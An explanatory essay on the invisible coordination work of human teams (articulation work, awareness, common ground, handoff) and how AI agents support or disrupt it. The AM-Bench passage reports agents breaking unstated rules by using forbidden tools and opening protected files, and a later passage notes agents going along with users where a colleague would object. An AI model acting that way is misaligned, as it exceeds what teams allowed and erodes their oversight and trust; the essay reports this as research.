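# How AI agents disrupt or support the invisible coordination work of human teams

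## What is the coordination work that nobody sees?

People who depend on one another to get something done spend part of their effort on the task and part on coordinating. They settle who takes which piece, notice that a colleague is running late and start on something else, and ask what "finished" means before promising it to a customer. Job descriptions rarely list this work and project plans rarely set aside time for it, but a team that stops doing it soon produces little.

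Researchers have studied this work since the 1980s, mostly in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how people work together through technology. Much of the vocabulary came from sociologists, and many of the early cases came from hospitals, offices and control rooms. The subject matters again because many teams now give part of their work to AI agents, software that carries out a job over several steps with some freedom to choose the next one. Researchers need names for what people were already doing before they can see what an agent might disrupt or take over.

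### Articulation work

The central term is articulation work, which means dividing, scheduling, fitting together and repairing the tasks of people who depend on one another. "Articulation" here means joining parts together, as in anatomy, rather than speaking clearly. The sociologist Anselm Strauss developed the idea in the mid-1980s from research in hospitals. In *The Articulation of Project Work*, Strauss (1988) defined it as the specifics of putting together tasks, sequences of tasks and clusters of tasks, up to lining up whole subprojects, so that work keeps flowing. He used a wider term, "articulation process", for everything an organisation does to bring its work together and keep it together, including finding money and people and a good deal of persuading and bargaining. CSCW researchers mostly adopted the narrower term.

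One of Strauss's examples, about nurses on a surgical ward, shows fairly clearly where the task stops and articulation begins. After certain operations patients easily develop chest infections, and the exercises that prevent them are simple. The patient takes deep breaths at regular intervals and coughs up phlegm. That is the task, and the patient can do much of it. But the exercises hurt, and the patient may well not do them without the articulation work around them. The nurse has to schedule them around the pain relief, for a time when the pain is below its peak. The nurse also has to explain them before the operation, because afterwards the patient is often too heavily medicated to take anything in, and has to judge how likely this patient is to get an infection, which determines how often and how hard to push. If the patient refuses, a respiratory therapist may come in with a machine.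 The therapist's visits then have to line up with the pain medication the nurse gives, which may be late because someone else on the ward needed the nurse first.

Strauss offered this as a theoretical scheme with illustrations and measured nothing, so it doesn't show how much of a working day articulation takes up. CSCW researchers wanted the scheme as a way of looking at work.

Kjeld Schmidt and Liam Bannon brought the idea into CSCW in a 1992 article, which Schmidt (2011) reprinted in *Cooperative Work and Coordinative Practices*. *Taking CSCW Seriously* (2020), an issue of a newsletter called 1992 that revisits the article, quotes its list of what cooperating workers must do with their separate activities: "divide, allocate, coordinate, schedule, mesh, interrelate, etc." Schmidt and Bannon called this work extraneous to the activities that directly make the product or deliver the service.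 They meant that working together requires things that working alone does not, rather than that the work is wasteful. So one rough test for telling articulation work from the task itself is to ask what would disappear if one person with enough time and skill did the whole job. The test is rough because, as Strauss pointed out, even a task that one worker carries out alone usually needs some interaction before and after to fit it to the other tasks around it.

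In their 1992 article, Schmidt and Bannon also warn that a shared calendar or task tracker settles some coordination questions for a while, but people then have to coordinate their use of the tool. The newsletter gives the example of teams that use Jira, a popular task-tracking program, but work from a wall of sticky notes before typing everything into Jira. On this view, software can support articulation work but never eliminate it. At about the same time, Jonathan Grudin was asking who ends up doing the extra work that software creates. Schmidt and Bannon were writing about far more rigid systems than today's, and had not seen an agent that could do some of the chasing and rescheduling itself.

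### Why records leave it out

Invisible work is work that others rely on but that plans, records and performance measures leave out. It overlaps with articulation work, but a full-time project coordinator's articulation work is visible, and a night cleaner's invisible work involves rather little coordinating. Strauss distinguished explicit articulation work, done by people whose assigned job is to coordinate, from implicit articulation work. His example of the implicit kind was secretaries on research projects, whom he called "invaluable, if usually unsung, heroic coordinators".

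Articulation work goes unrecorded partly because people rarely notice it when it succeeds. Strauss described a routine hip replacement, an operation with many specialists, a lot of equipment and a long recovery. If everything goes more or less as expected, neither staff nor patient complains about a "lack of coordination". The staff may even feel that the coordination happens automatically, and be unable to say how. It depends on years of training, negotiation and experience with the equipment, but people notice it only when something disrupts the work, and then only for a while. A manager who judges a ward's coordination by complaints and delays will therefore see articulation work mainly when it fails.

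The other part has to do with whom and what people choose to look at. Star and Strauss argued in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999) that no work is inherently visible or invisible, and that people negotiate what will count as work. The podcast Talking About Organizations sorts their cases by whether the worker, the product or both are out of view. In domestic service, an employer enjoys the clean house but treats the person who cleaned it as what Star and Strauss call a "non-person". On a hospital ward, everybody can see the nurse at the bedside, but the careful timing of the pain relief isn't recorded in anyone's figures.

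If organisations recorded more of this work, workers could get credit for it, but managers could also count, compare and ration it. Suppose a hospital logged every explanation that a nurse gives before surgery. The nurses could point to the log when they asked for more staff. An administrator could also use it to set a standard of eight minutes per explanation, and then call in the nurse who spent twenty on a frightened patient. Articulation work needs discretion, which people lose when somebody checks each step.

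Strauss's article describes an extreme case of someone who needed to hide coordination work. The general in charge of defending Berlin in 1945 could not trust headquarters for supplies or information, and privately aimed to hold out as long as possible with the least destruction to the city and its civilians. The general achieved this partly by concealing much of the arranging from the high command. Most workplaces have milder versions, such as the colleague who quietly covers for a struggling teammate and doesn't want the boss to know. Whether to make such work visible is a decision about power as well as credit, and the people who do the work may reasonably want it to stay hidden.

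### Awareness in a London control room

Awareness, in CSCW, means knowing what others in the team are doing well enough to fit one's own actions to theirs. A classic example comes from the London Underground. Heath and Luff (1991), in *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, studied the line control rooms, looking for the informal practices by which the staff there pass on information and coordinate a mixed collection of tasks. Two jobs matter here. The line controller manages the running of the trains, and an information assistant, working within earshot, tells the passengers what is going on. When the service goes wrong, their cooperation runs roughly like this:

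1. The controller decides to change the course of a particular train and starts making the arrangements.
2. The assistant is busy with something else but has been keeping an eye and an ear on the controller all along, and picks up the change while the controller is still dealing with it.
3. The assistant works out what the change will mean for people waiting on the platforms.
4. The assistant announces it to the passengers. The controller has not asked for an announcement, and the two have hardly spoken.

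Controllers and assistants make their own activity easier to follow, for example by raising their voices a little or by staring noticeably at a display so that the other person looks too. The assistant monitors continuously, including through long stretches when there is nothing to pick up, while the controller shapes what there is to hear. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a Microsoft Research paper (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), cites the study for the point that good collaboration depends on deliberate and often subtle signals about what matters, aimed at the people to whom it matters.

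The arrangement also depends on the two sharing a room and being able to hear each other. If the assistant were in another building, or if both wore headphones, the second step would fail. The controller would then have to stop and brief the assistant in the middle of a disruption, which is the worst time for it.

In 1992, Paul Dourish and Victoria Bellotti drew attention to the effort that awareness requires. As Lindley and colleagues summarise it, people have to work both to share information and to take it in. This takes little effort in the control room, where a speaker can just raise their voice, but a scattered team has to do more. If eight people each write one status update a day and read everyone else's, the team writes eight updates and does fifty-six readings, most of which won't change what anyone does. People sensibly start skimming, so they miss the update that mattered.

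Later CSCW researchers, including Carl Gutwin and Saul Greenberg, worked out what awareness in a shared workspace consists of. For people who work with AI agents, *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in scientific research, uses "awareness" to mean the visibility of actions, intermediate outputs, decisions, errors and consequences. This requires more than awareness did in the control room, where both parties could assume the other was a competent person doing a familiar job.

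### Common ground, handoff and repair

Knowing what a colleague is doing is different from agreeing with them about what the work is. Common ground is what team members all know about their current work, and know that they all know. Two colleagues may each have heard that a deadline has moved to Friday, but if neither is sure that the other has heard, one will send a reminder, or hold back a job the other was ready to take, as if the news had never arrived.

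People establish common ground by asking, confirming and correcting, a process the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan named "grounding" in 1991. Repeating a phone number back to the caller is grounding, and so is nodding. According to Liang and colleagues' summary of the theory, people aim for enough mutual understanding for the activity at hand. Perfect understanding would take forever. "Meet me at the station" is enough for two commuters who use the same station every morning, but not for two visitors to a city with five stations.

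Conversation makes all this easy, because a puzzled look gets an answer within a second. Grounding is harder when people work at different times, and sharing a file isn't enough to achieve it. Schmidt and Bannon argued in 1992 that people who see the same entry in the same database still have to work out what it means for them, and agree on that at least locally and for the time being. They reserved the term "common information space" for the entries together with the meanings people have given them.

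A handoff is the passing of a task, with the responsibility for it, from one person or agent to another. A lot of trouble starts when the task is passed on without the responsibility. For example, a file may land in someone's folder without that person thinking they are now responsible for it. Hospitals face this problem after every operation, when an almost completely different set of workers takes over the patient. Strauss borrowed another case from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who had observed an artificial intelligence research programme in the 1980s. A researcher there would take a problem from the main project, work on it alone for a while and then "restore" it. Restoring it could be difficult when researchers had a lot of freedom and nobody had made the articulation work explicit.

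Repair means noticing that understandings or actions no longer fit together, and correcting that. Most repairs are tiny, such as saying "no, the other Tuesday", but some are larger. In the surgical ward Strauss describes, a patient who gets a chest infection despite everyone's care may stop trusting the staff, who then have to rebuild that trust as well as treat the infection.

### What a plan can and cannot do

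Even a good plan leaves people with coordination work to do. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made the best-known case for this in 1987, arguing that plans are resources for action but "do not in any strong sense determine its course". A plan is useful because it leaves out most of the detail of the situations in which people will use it, since nobody could write or read one that included everything. Somebody then has to supply the missing detail when the plan is carried out.

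In 1983, Suchman found that office clerks produced orderly files by solving problems and negotiating with colleagues, rather than by executing a procedure, as was usually assumed. They worked until they had a result that everyone could treat as the procedure having been followed. Schmidt and Bannon added the evidence of the work-to-rule, a form of protest in which employees do exactly what the procedures require and nothing more. They wrote that this usually brings the office to a halt very quickly. They cite no disputes and give no figures, but workers would hardly use the tactic if following the rules were enough to get the work done.

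In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the builders of the first office automation systems wrote office procedures into software that moved information from one step to the next. The systems handled unforeseen events poorly, and Beau Sheil called this approach "automating a fiction". A few years later, the designers of an experimental program called XCP intended it to track people and prod them through a formal plan, which is similar to what some companies now want from an AI agent. The designers reported that the plan was difficult to develop and debug, which Schmidt and Bannon found unsurprising. The team behind another system, DOMINO, started from fixed procedures and began work on a more open-ended version after testing a prototype.

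Schmidt and Bannon still saw a use for written procedures, although people who cite Suchman sometimes talk as if she had shown them to be useless. Workers can use a procedure to avoid a pitfall, decide which question to tackle first, or remember how to start up a power plant, and some procedures carry legal requirements with real penalties. Schmidt and Bannon wanted software that let workers inspect the plan, adapt or bypass it when the situation required, and tell their colleagues they had done so.

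### Four people release a product update

An invented but ordinary example shows how these terms fit together. Maya programs an app for booking holidays, Tom tests it, Priya writes the help pages and Luis answers customers. On Thursday at noon, they are due to release an update that lets customers claim refunds.

On Monday they divide the work and schedule the testing for Wednesday, because Tom is away on Tuesday. This is the most explicit kind of articulation work, and they record it in a checklist with four names and a time.

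On Tuesday Priya looks through the code repository, the shared store of the program's files and their change history. She sees that Maya has renamed a button, so she redoes the screenshots in the help pages without being asked. This is awareness, and it took work from both of them, since Maya wrote a clear description of the change and Priya spent ten minutes reading. Developers use such tools for more than storage. Grinter observed one organisation's use of a configuration management tool (software that keeps track of versions) and found that developers routinely used it to make their coordination less complicated.

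On Wednesday morning Maya writes in the team chat that refunds are done. Tom asks whether that means written, or written and combined with everyone else's changes. Maya replies that they are only written. Tom's question is grounding, and it probably saves half a day of testing the wrong version. Maya then combines the pieces. Grinter's *Recomposition*, a study of three software organisations, treats this job as a form of articulation work in its own right. Maya then hands the update off to Tom in a message that lists what has changed and what Maya has not tried, and ends by saying that Tom now decides whether it is fit to release. Without that last line, Tom would have had the task, but nobody would have been quite sure who had the responsibility.

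At eleven on Thursday the payment processor has an outage, which the checklist doesn't cover. Maya, Tom and Priya agree on a call to move the release to three o'clock. They keep the steps in the same order because the legal text still has to go up before the button appears. They are using the plan as a resource, in Suchman's sense. None of them edits the checklist or thinks of Luis.

So at a quarter past twelve Luis is telling customers they can claim refunds in the app. One writes back that there is no such button. The team then does the work of repair: Luis asks in the chat, Maya apologises and gives the new time, Luis writes again to the six affected customers, and Priya makes a note to include customer support in the call next time.

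By Friday the task tracker shows four closed tasks and a release time, but it has no record of Tom's question, Priya's ten minutes or the second round of messages to six customers. If Tom hadn't asked, the tracker might well have had a fifth entry for a bug.

### Where AI agents come in

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions over several steps, such as editing files or sending messages, with some freedom to decide what to do next. Agents now work in the same places where Maya's team coordinated. In a team chat, an agent can read the channel and reply when someone calls on it, and a proactive agent also posts without being asked. In a shared document, it can draft, comment and revise alongside the human authors. In a code repository, it can change files based on a written task description and submit the changes for a person to review.

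Research teams have started to use AI agents in their work. Liang and colleagues list agents that search the literature, run analyses, revise manuscripts and simulate peer review. Lindley and colleagues followed a small scientific team between March and June 2026 as it moved from occasional use of AI to a structured routine. The team kept shared repositories of background material for the agents and wrote specifications of what the agents should do. Its members found that writing this down also helped them understand one another. In a second team, which does machine-learning research, some members adopted coding agents and others did not, so colleagues on the same project worked in quite different ways.

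Terms like "common ground" need some care when applied to agents, because common ground is defined by what people know. Lindley and colleagues use "understand" in a purely practical sense when they write about an agent, to refer to the representations it keeps and the actions it produces. This usage seems sensible, and it leaves open how much of the coordination described above an agent can share in.

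The refund update illustrates their main worry. An agent relies mainly on what people have written down, and written goals and plans can stay unchanged after their writers have changed their minds. Maya, Tom and Priya dropped the noon release on a call at about eleven but didn't update the checklist. An agent assigned to announce the update, with only the checklist to go by, would have announced it at noon.

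## What must an AI agent do to carry its share of coordination?

An agent that announces the refund feature at noon has done its task but none of the coordination around it. A human assistant would probably have noticed that the button wasn't there yet, or asked whether noon still held. Long before language models existed, engineers who studied cockpits and control rooms listed what a machine would need in order to do the same. Lindley and colleagues still draw on those lists when writing about today's agents.

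### Four requirements and ten challenges

The best-known list comes from Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They start with people. In their account, people who coordinate over an extended series of actions must do four things:

- enter a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work together, repair misunderstandings and sometimes put the team's goals ahead of their own;
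- be predictable to one another;
- be directable, so that each can change what the others are doing when conditions change;
- maintain common ground.

The Compact includes a duty to warn the others before leaving it. Drivers rushing someone to hospital, for example, may switch on their emergency blinkers to warn other drivers not to expect normal behaviour from them. Maintaining common ground also takes continual effort, even with good equipment. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large display that the staff shared. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one staff member had seen it and had to call to make sure, which was an aide's job.

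The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines, and three of them concern the agreement to work together. An agent has to enter a Basic Compact (challenge 1), which includes telling its teammates when it is failing or about to fail. It has to negotiate goals (7), because a team may need new goals when its situation changes. Planning software has to be collaborative (8), so that people can revise a plan that the team has already half carried out. Klein and colleagues thought that most planning software of the time failed here, because it took in a fixed set of goals and produced a supposedly complete plan. Suchman had made much the same complaint about plans in offices.

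Another three concern whether teammates can understand and direct the agent. It must be predictable (3) and directable (4), and make its status and intentions obvious (5). Airline pilots using the most advanced flight-deck automation sometimes wondered what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. To make agents directable, Klein and colleagues favoured policies, meaning explicit limits that people can change while the system is running. For example, a team might forbid an agent to message customers during an outage, then lift the ban an hour later.

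The agent also needs an adequate model of what its teammates are doing (2), including whether someone is in trouble or has already found a way around a disruption. To build that model, it has to interpret their signals (6), including pauses and a quickening pace. The information assistant in the London control room did this all day. Klein and colleagues thought few agents in 2004 could do it to any substantial degree.

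The remaining challenges are to help manage the team's attention (9) and to limit the effort that coordination takes (10). When ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, the autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. The crew may learn of the problem only when the autopilot reaches its limit, and then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to handle. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but it tends to go off too early or too late. An agent that reports everything also fails, because somebody has to read the reports.

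Some of these demands conflict. Klein and colleagues noted that an agent that adapts to one person's way of working may become harder for that person to predict. They argued from cases and principles and ran no experiment, so designers can't use their list to determine which challenge matters most. The list is still fairly useful as a set of questions, though, because nothing in it depends on how the machine works inside.

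### Observability, predictability and directability

Ten challenges are a lot to design for, and other researchers worked with fewer. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) named two properties that designers should build in from the start, observability and directability. In 2014 Matthew Johnson and colleagues added predictability in an approach called coactive design.

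Designers had mostly asked which jobs to give the machine and how much freedom to allow it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, an earlier statement of the approach, put interdependence at the centre instead. A designer who works this way looks at each step of the job and asks what the person needs from the machine there, and what the machine needs from the person. Suppose that Maya's team gives a coding agent the job of rebuilding the payment form:

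- **Observability** means that teammates can see what the agent is doing and how far it has got. The agent lists the files it is changing and reports that two tests still fail, so Tom doesn't start testing yet.
- **Predictability** means that teammates can rely on what it will do next when they plan their own work. The agent always leaves its changes for a person to approve, so Priya can finish her screenshots without worrying that the form will change under her at lunchtime.
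- **Directability** means that teammates can redirect it in the middle of the work. Maya tells it to leave the refund button alone, and it drops that part and carries on with the rest.

The three depend on one another. Maya can't redirect an agent whose work she can't see, and being able to redirect it helps little if she learns what it did only afterwards. They also apply in both directions, since the agent needs to see what its teammates have decided.

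Predictability is probably the hardest of the three for current agents. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, give three reasons. An agent chooses and revises its steps as it goes, so nobody can know the full path beforehand. It produces fluent explanations and documents whose basis is hard to check. It can also change between jobs, because the supplier updates the model or the agent's stored memory grows, so what a colleague has learned about its habits over several months may be out of date. Theories of human teams generally assume that working together brings people's expectations closer. Lou and colleagues argue that with such agents, repeated updating may instead widen a divergence, and that a team can feel it shares a picture of the work while it is losing oversight. Their paper is a theoretical commentary without data, though the point that updates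 can change an agent's behavior needs little proof.

### Software in one seat of a drone crew

In the 2010s, Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and colleagues tested what happens when a program joins a crew. They used a simulator in which a crew of three flies a drone to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route, the pilot controls speed and altitude, and the photographer takes the pictures. Each has information the others need and shares it in typed messages.

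In an experiment published in 2018, McNeese and colleagues compared three kinds of crew, with ten crews of each kind. The pilot was either a "synthetic teammate" (a program that simulated human thinking), a human beginner, or an experienced member of the research team. Crews with the synthetic pilot did about as well on the overall mission score as crews with a human beginner, but processed targets less efficiently. Crews with the experienced pilot did better than both. With only ten crews of each kind, the similar mission scores are weak evidence that the program was as good as a beginner.

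The team also distinguished between pushing and pulling information. A pilot who reports the altitude before the photographer asks is pushing information, and a photographer who has to ask for it is pulling. In a related analysis, Demir and colleagues found that crews with the synthetic pilot did less of both than all-human crews did. Crews that pushed more information tended to have better awareness and better results. The program could fly the drone, but a pilot also has to keep the rest of the crew informed.

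These experiments are dated. The program could handle only a narrow range of typed English, which probably discouraged its teammates from talking to it, and language models have removed that limit. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) describes another crew of this type, with an AI navigator and a human pilot and photographer. The distinction between pushing and pulling is still useful because it lets researchers count coordination separately from task performance.

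### How language models establish common ground

A language model may do little grounding even if it can hold a conversation about almost anything. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) measured this using real conversations between teachers and pupils, emotional supporters and people seeking help, and fundraisers and potential donors. For each message from the teacher, supporter or fundraiser, GPT-3.5 received the preceding conversation and wrote a replacement. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for the model, which never asked for clarification in the emotional support conversations.

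The same researchers traced part of the gap to preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate more highly. They also tried a prompt designed to close the gap. In the emotional support conversations, it raised follow-up questions to 42% of messages, compared with 28% for the human supporters, but the model still didn't ask clarifying questions at the points where the humans had.

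Those conversations were simulations with a model that is now several generations old. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real use from two collections of chats with OpenAI models. Users sought to clarify in 6% of their turns and the assistants in 2%. This is the source of the often-repeated finding that models clarify a third as often as people. Users were also about sixteen times as likely as the assistants to ask a follow-up question. Comparing users with assistants is a little misleading, though, because their roles differ. In a third collection, where a human played the assistant, that human also clarified in only 2% of turns.

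A better sign of trouble in the logs is how often users had to correct a misunderstanding. They did so in 18% of their turns with the models, against 3% with the human-played assistant. The human-played assistant mostly handled simpler requests, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Misunderstandings also clustered. In one of the collections, the chance that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding was initially 12%, and rose to 30% if the user's previous turn had also dealt with one.

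*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that paired 40 people with GPT-4.1 on a puzzle. One partner saw a target pattern of four pieces, and the other had to build it from 24 similar-looking pieces by following typed instructions. In half of the pairs, the partner giving instructions could also see the work in progress, and these pairs built the exact pattern significantly more often.

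Human pairs who lose the shared view usually compensate by talking, asking and checking more. Without a shared view, the pairs with GPT-4.1 instead clarified less, repaired fewer misunderstandings, and mostly accepted whatever the other had written. Two exchanges in the logs may explain this. When one participant placed a piece and asked whether it was right, the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece. Another participant told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. Success rates didn't improve over the four puzzles in either condition.

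Each combination of role and view had only ten people, and the comparison with human pairs relies on earlier studies. Poelitz and colleagues also limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1. Still, the forgotten rotation is a clear failure of common ground, since the person had good reason to think the matter was settled. The people adapted more than the model did. Some began calling pieces by the software's identification numbers and kept track of those numbers themselves.

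For *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners at large technology companies and sorted their accounts by who has to notice and fix misunderstandings. In "one-shot assistance" the person corrects a finished output. In "weak collaboration" the many rounds of exchange look like teamwork, but the person still has to work out what went wrong and supply the missing assumptions. The system helps with this only in "grounded collaboration", for example by restating its assumptions before it acts. Interviews can't show how common each kind is, but teams can apply the distinction to any agent by checking who fixed the misunderstandings over the past week.

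Some of the difficulty comes from people. Poelitz and colleagues cite research in which people were less willing to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was a machine. Lindley and colleagues write that models can fail to ask clarifying questions and are inconsistent about stating their assumptions. The evidence they cite includes a study of people seeking common ground with a chatbot (Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin, 2025).

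### What newer models do better

When an agent guesses wrong, it may take thirty more steps based on that guess, whereas a chatbot wastes only one answer. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each of a set of tasks and supplied it at different points in the work. They tested several kinds of information, including the goal (what the user wanted) and the input (which data to use). The table gives their results on one set of tasks that agents carry out with software tools. Each figure is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

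| When the agent gets the missing information | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A late answer about the goal is nearly useless, because almost everything the agent has done by then depends on it. Gulati and colleagues say information about the input is useful until about halfway through the task, though in their figures most of the benefit is gone by 30%. At 90% the answer seems to do harm, perhaps because the agent tries to rework a nearly finished job. Some of these figures rest on few cases, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single number.

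Three models then decided for themselves whether to ask, in 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and in those its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Newer models have narrowed the gap mainly in whether they ask questions at all. GPT-3.5 almost never asked for clarification, while GPT-5.2 did so in half of its sessions, although the tasks were too different for a strict comparison. Some products now ask a few questions before starting a long research task. Poelitz and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies in which people and models converged on shared names for things, which GPT-4.1 mostly failed to do in the puzzle. The models that Gulati and colleagues tested still timed their questions poorly, but all of them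 have since been replaced.

Models can also ask good questions when a team arranges for it. The scientific team that Lindley and colleagues followed had its agent ask structured questions, one at a time, before any analysis began. Team members often gathered around the session and worked out the answers together. Once, three people gave three different answers to the same question. They hadn't known that they disagreed, and the agent's question helped them establish common ground.

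More recent models still handle unstated rules badly. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in 20,160 runs of 48 tasks. They made a task's goal, context or rules vague, or left them out. Unclear goals reduced the task completion rate by 57 percentage points. Unclear rules reduced it by only 2 points, but the share of runs in which the agent followed the rules fell by 73 points.

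Part of that fall was unavoidable, because an agent can't follow a rule that nobody has told it, and Huang and colleagues had deliberately placed forbidden tools within reach. But the agent could have asked before it opened a protected file. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the questions agents did ask would help them complete much of the unfinished work but wouldn't prevent most of the rule-breaking. Rule-breaking is more worrying for a team than unfinished work, because people notice when a task stalls but usually don't notice when a finished task broke a rule. It also often involves rules that teams rarely write down, such as checking with Luis before using a particular customer list.

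How often the agents asked questions depended more on the harness, the software that feeds a model information and runs its tools, than on the model itself. A team that wants more or earlier questions may therefore get further by changing the harness than by waiting for the next model.

### Tool or teammate

Researchers disagree about whether a system that partly meets some of these requirements should be called a teammate. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, think it should, because current agents plan, act over many steps, revise their own work and take on roles that other people's work depends on. In their view, people who treat such an agent as a fixed tool will underuse it. They also think much of the research on human teams applies to agents, from assigning roles to building shared expectations. But they list important differences from human teammates. An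 agent can't be fully responsible for a decision, and it may go along with what its user seems to want when a colleague would object.

Hughes and Habli reviewed 53 papers, reporting 54 experiments, that were presented as studies of human-AI teams, to see what researchers have used the word "team" for. In the largest group, with 18 studies, one person accepted or rejected recommendations from one AI system. In others, people and software played a video game as equals, or filled different roles in a crew of three or more. A finding about sharing leadership in the video game is of little use to someone accepting or rejecting labels on photographs, although findings from both settings appear in the literature as facts about human-AI teams.

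They then compared the studies with a common definition, which requires the AI to act as a team member and have unique and complementary capabilities. On a strict reading, 25 of the 54 experiments (46%) would fail: the 18 recommendation studies, because the AI in them is hard to tell from a tool, and seven others, because the people and the AI had interchangeable roles. Those seven include games in which a person and a program pass a ball to each other and either can take the lead. This looks more like teamwork than most of the experiments that would remain, so the problem is probably more with the definition than with the experiments.

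Hughes and Habli's deeper objection is that the definition comes from research on human teams, so researchers who use it judge software by human characteristics. They point out that, with some generosity, one could find interdependence in a calculator. Calling an agent a "teammate" also creates expectations that nobody has tested for the agent in question. People expect a teammate to speak up when it is struggling, to remember a correction, and to care whether the release goes well. GPT-4.1 failed to remember a correction in a four-piece puzzle. Experiments can settle the separate question of whether calling an agent an employee changes how carefully people check its work.

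Only one author coded the studies in the review, and the search ended in April 2025, before most of the recent work on agents. The review also covered only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it could have missed studies of "human-autonomy teams", the term the drone researchers preferred. But its main complaint, that one word covers very different arrangements, doesn't depend on the exact count.

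Klein and colleagues did much to popularise the phrase "team player" for machines, but they kept it in quotation marks and wrote that no automation "today or on the horizon" could fully enter the Basic Compact that people make with each other. At best, they expected agents to join a team as a young child or a novice might, taking language literally and missing nuance. Today's agents handle language far better than that, but they are uneven in ways that a novice isn't. For example, a novice on Maya's team couldn't rebuild the payment form in an afternoon, but would probably ask before emailing every customer.

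When a team decides how to work with an agent, what the agent does where people depend on it matters more than whether it is called a colleague. Hughes and Habli suggest that researchers report who depends on whom, who leads and how information flows, and a working team could write down the same things. Luis, for example, needs to know whether the agent will tell him that the release has moved.

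## Do agents remove coordination work or move it to other people?

If the agent tells Luis that the release has moved, Maya doesn't have to. But somebody had to tell the agent, and Priya may now be reading its messages before they go to customers. The team could have less coordination work than before, or about the same amount spread over different people. Researchers who study software for groups worried about the second possibility long before AI agents existed.

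### Who does the work and who benefits

*Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988) argues that companies got little from their heavy spending on group software in large part because the people who benefited from it were often not the people who had to do extra work to keep it going. Grudin's simplest example is an automatic meeting scheduler, which searches everyone's electronic calendar for a time when all of them are free. The manager who calls the meeting benefits, but the scheduler works only if everyone keeps an electronic calendar, and at the time mostly managers with secretaries did. Few of their subordinates would take on that chore for the manager's convenience, so the scheduler treated all their hours as free and booked meetings over their real commitments.

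Recorded voice messages are a closer parallel to AI. The sender saves time because speaking is faster than typing, but the listener loses time because they can't skim a recording or stop the speaker to ask about an unclear passage. Grudin thought people would accept voice messages where everyone sends and receives about equally, and perhaps where the sender outranks the listener. Managers kept approving such products, in Grudin's view, because they could easily picture the benefit to people like themselves and were much less aware of the extra work for others.

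Like a voice message, a document written by an agent is quick to produce but can be slow to take in. The document is also harder to avoid than the meeting scheduler was, which makes the problem worse. People could make the scheduler fail by not keeping a calendar, but Tom can't really ignore a document that Maya sends for review, whoever or whatever wrote it. An AI tool can therefore spread through a team even while it takes the team more time than it saves.

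### An hour saved and 75 minutes lost

Grudin asked whether a system is worth having if it takes an hour a week from every member of a group and saves one person an hour. In a hypothetical example, Maya saves 60 minutes by having an agent write the design document for a new feature. Tom, Priya and Luis each spend 25 minutes more reviewing it than they would have spent on a document she wrote herself, because it is longer and doesn't explain why she chose this design.

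| Person | Minutes gained or lost |
|---|---|
| Maya (author) | +60 |
| Tom (reviewer) | −25 |
| Priya (reviewer) | −25 |
| Luis (reviewer) | −25 |
| The team | −15 |

Maya sees that she gained an hour, so she can honestly tell her manager that the agent saves time. Each reviewer just sees a slightly annoying document, and nobody notices the 15 minutes.

Small changes in the numbers would reverse the result. With only two reviewers, the team would gain 10 minutes. With three, it would gain 5 if Maya spent 10 minutes cutting the document and that saved each reader 10. Taking turns would share the extra work equally, which is Grudin's condition for voice messages. That would be fair, but everyone would still lose time. If each of the four wrote one such document, each would save 60 minutes on their own and lose 25 on each of the other three. They would all end up 15 minutes worse off, even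 though each could point to an hour that the agent saved.

The 25 minutes must also be time that reviewers would not have spent on a document written by a person. A study that attributes all reviewing time to AI will report a much larger loss.

### Context that a colleague would already have

Some of the new work falls on the person using the AI. In Larsen-Ledet (2026), *Generative AI at Work*, this work comes in two kinds. Mundane articulation adds nothing beyond making the output suit the person and the situation, such as telling the system yet again that "article" means an academic article, or that slides have to follow the company template. Productive articulation also improves the user's own idea of what the work is for. People sometimes solve a problem just by explaining it to a colleague who never gets to speak, and explaining it to an AI can have the same effect. So can answering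 an AI's questions, as happened when an agent exposed a disagreement in Lindley and colleagues' scientific team. ("Articulation" here has a good deal of its everyday sense of putting things into words, although Larsen-Ledet draws the parallel with articulation work among colleagues.)

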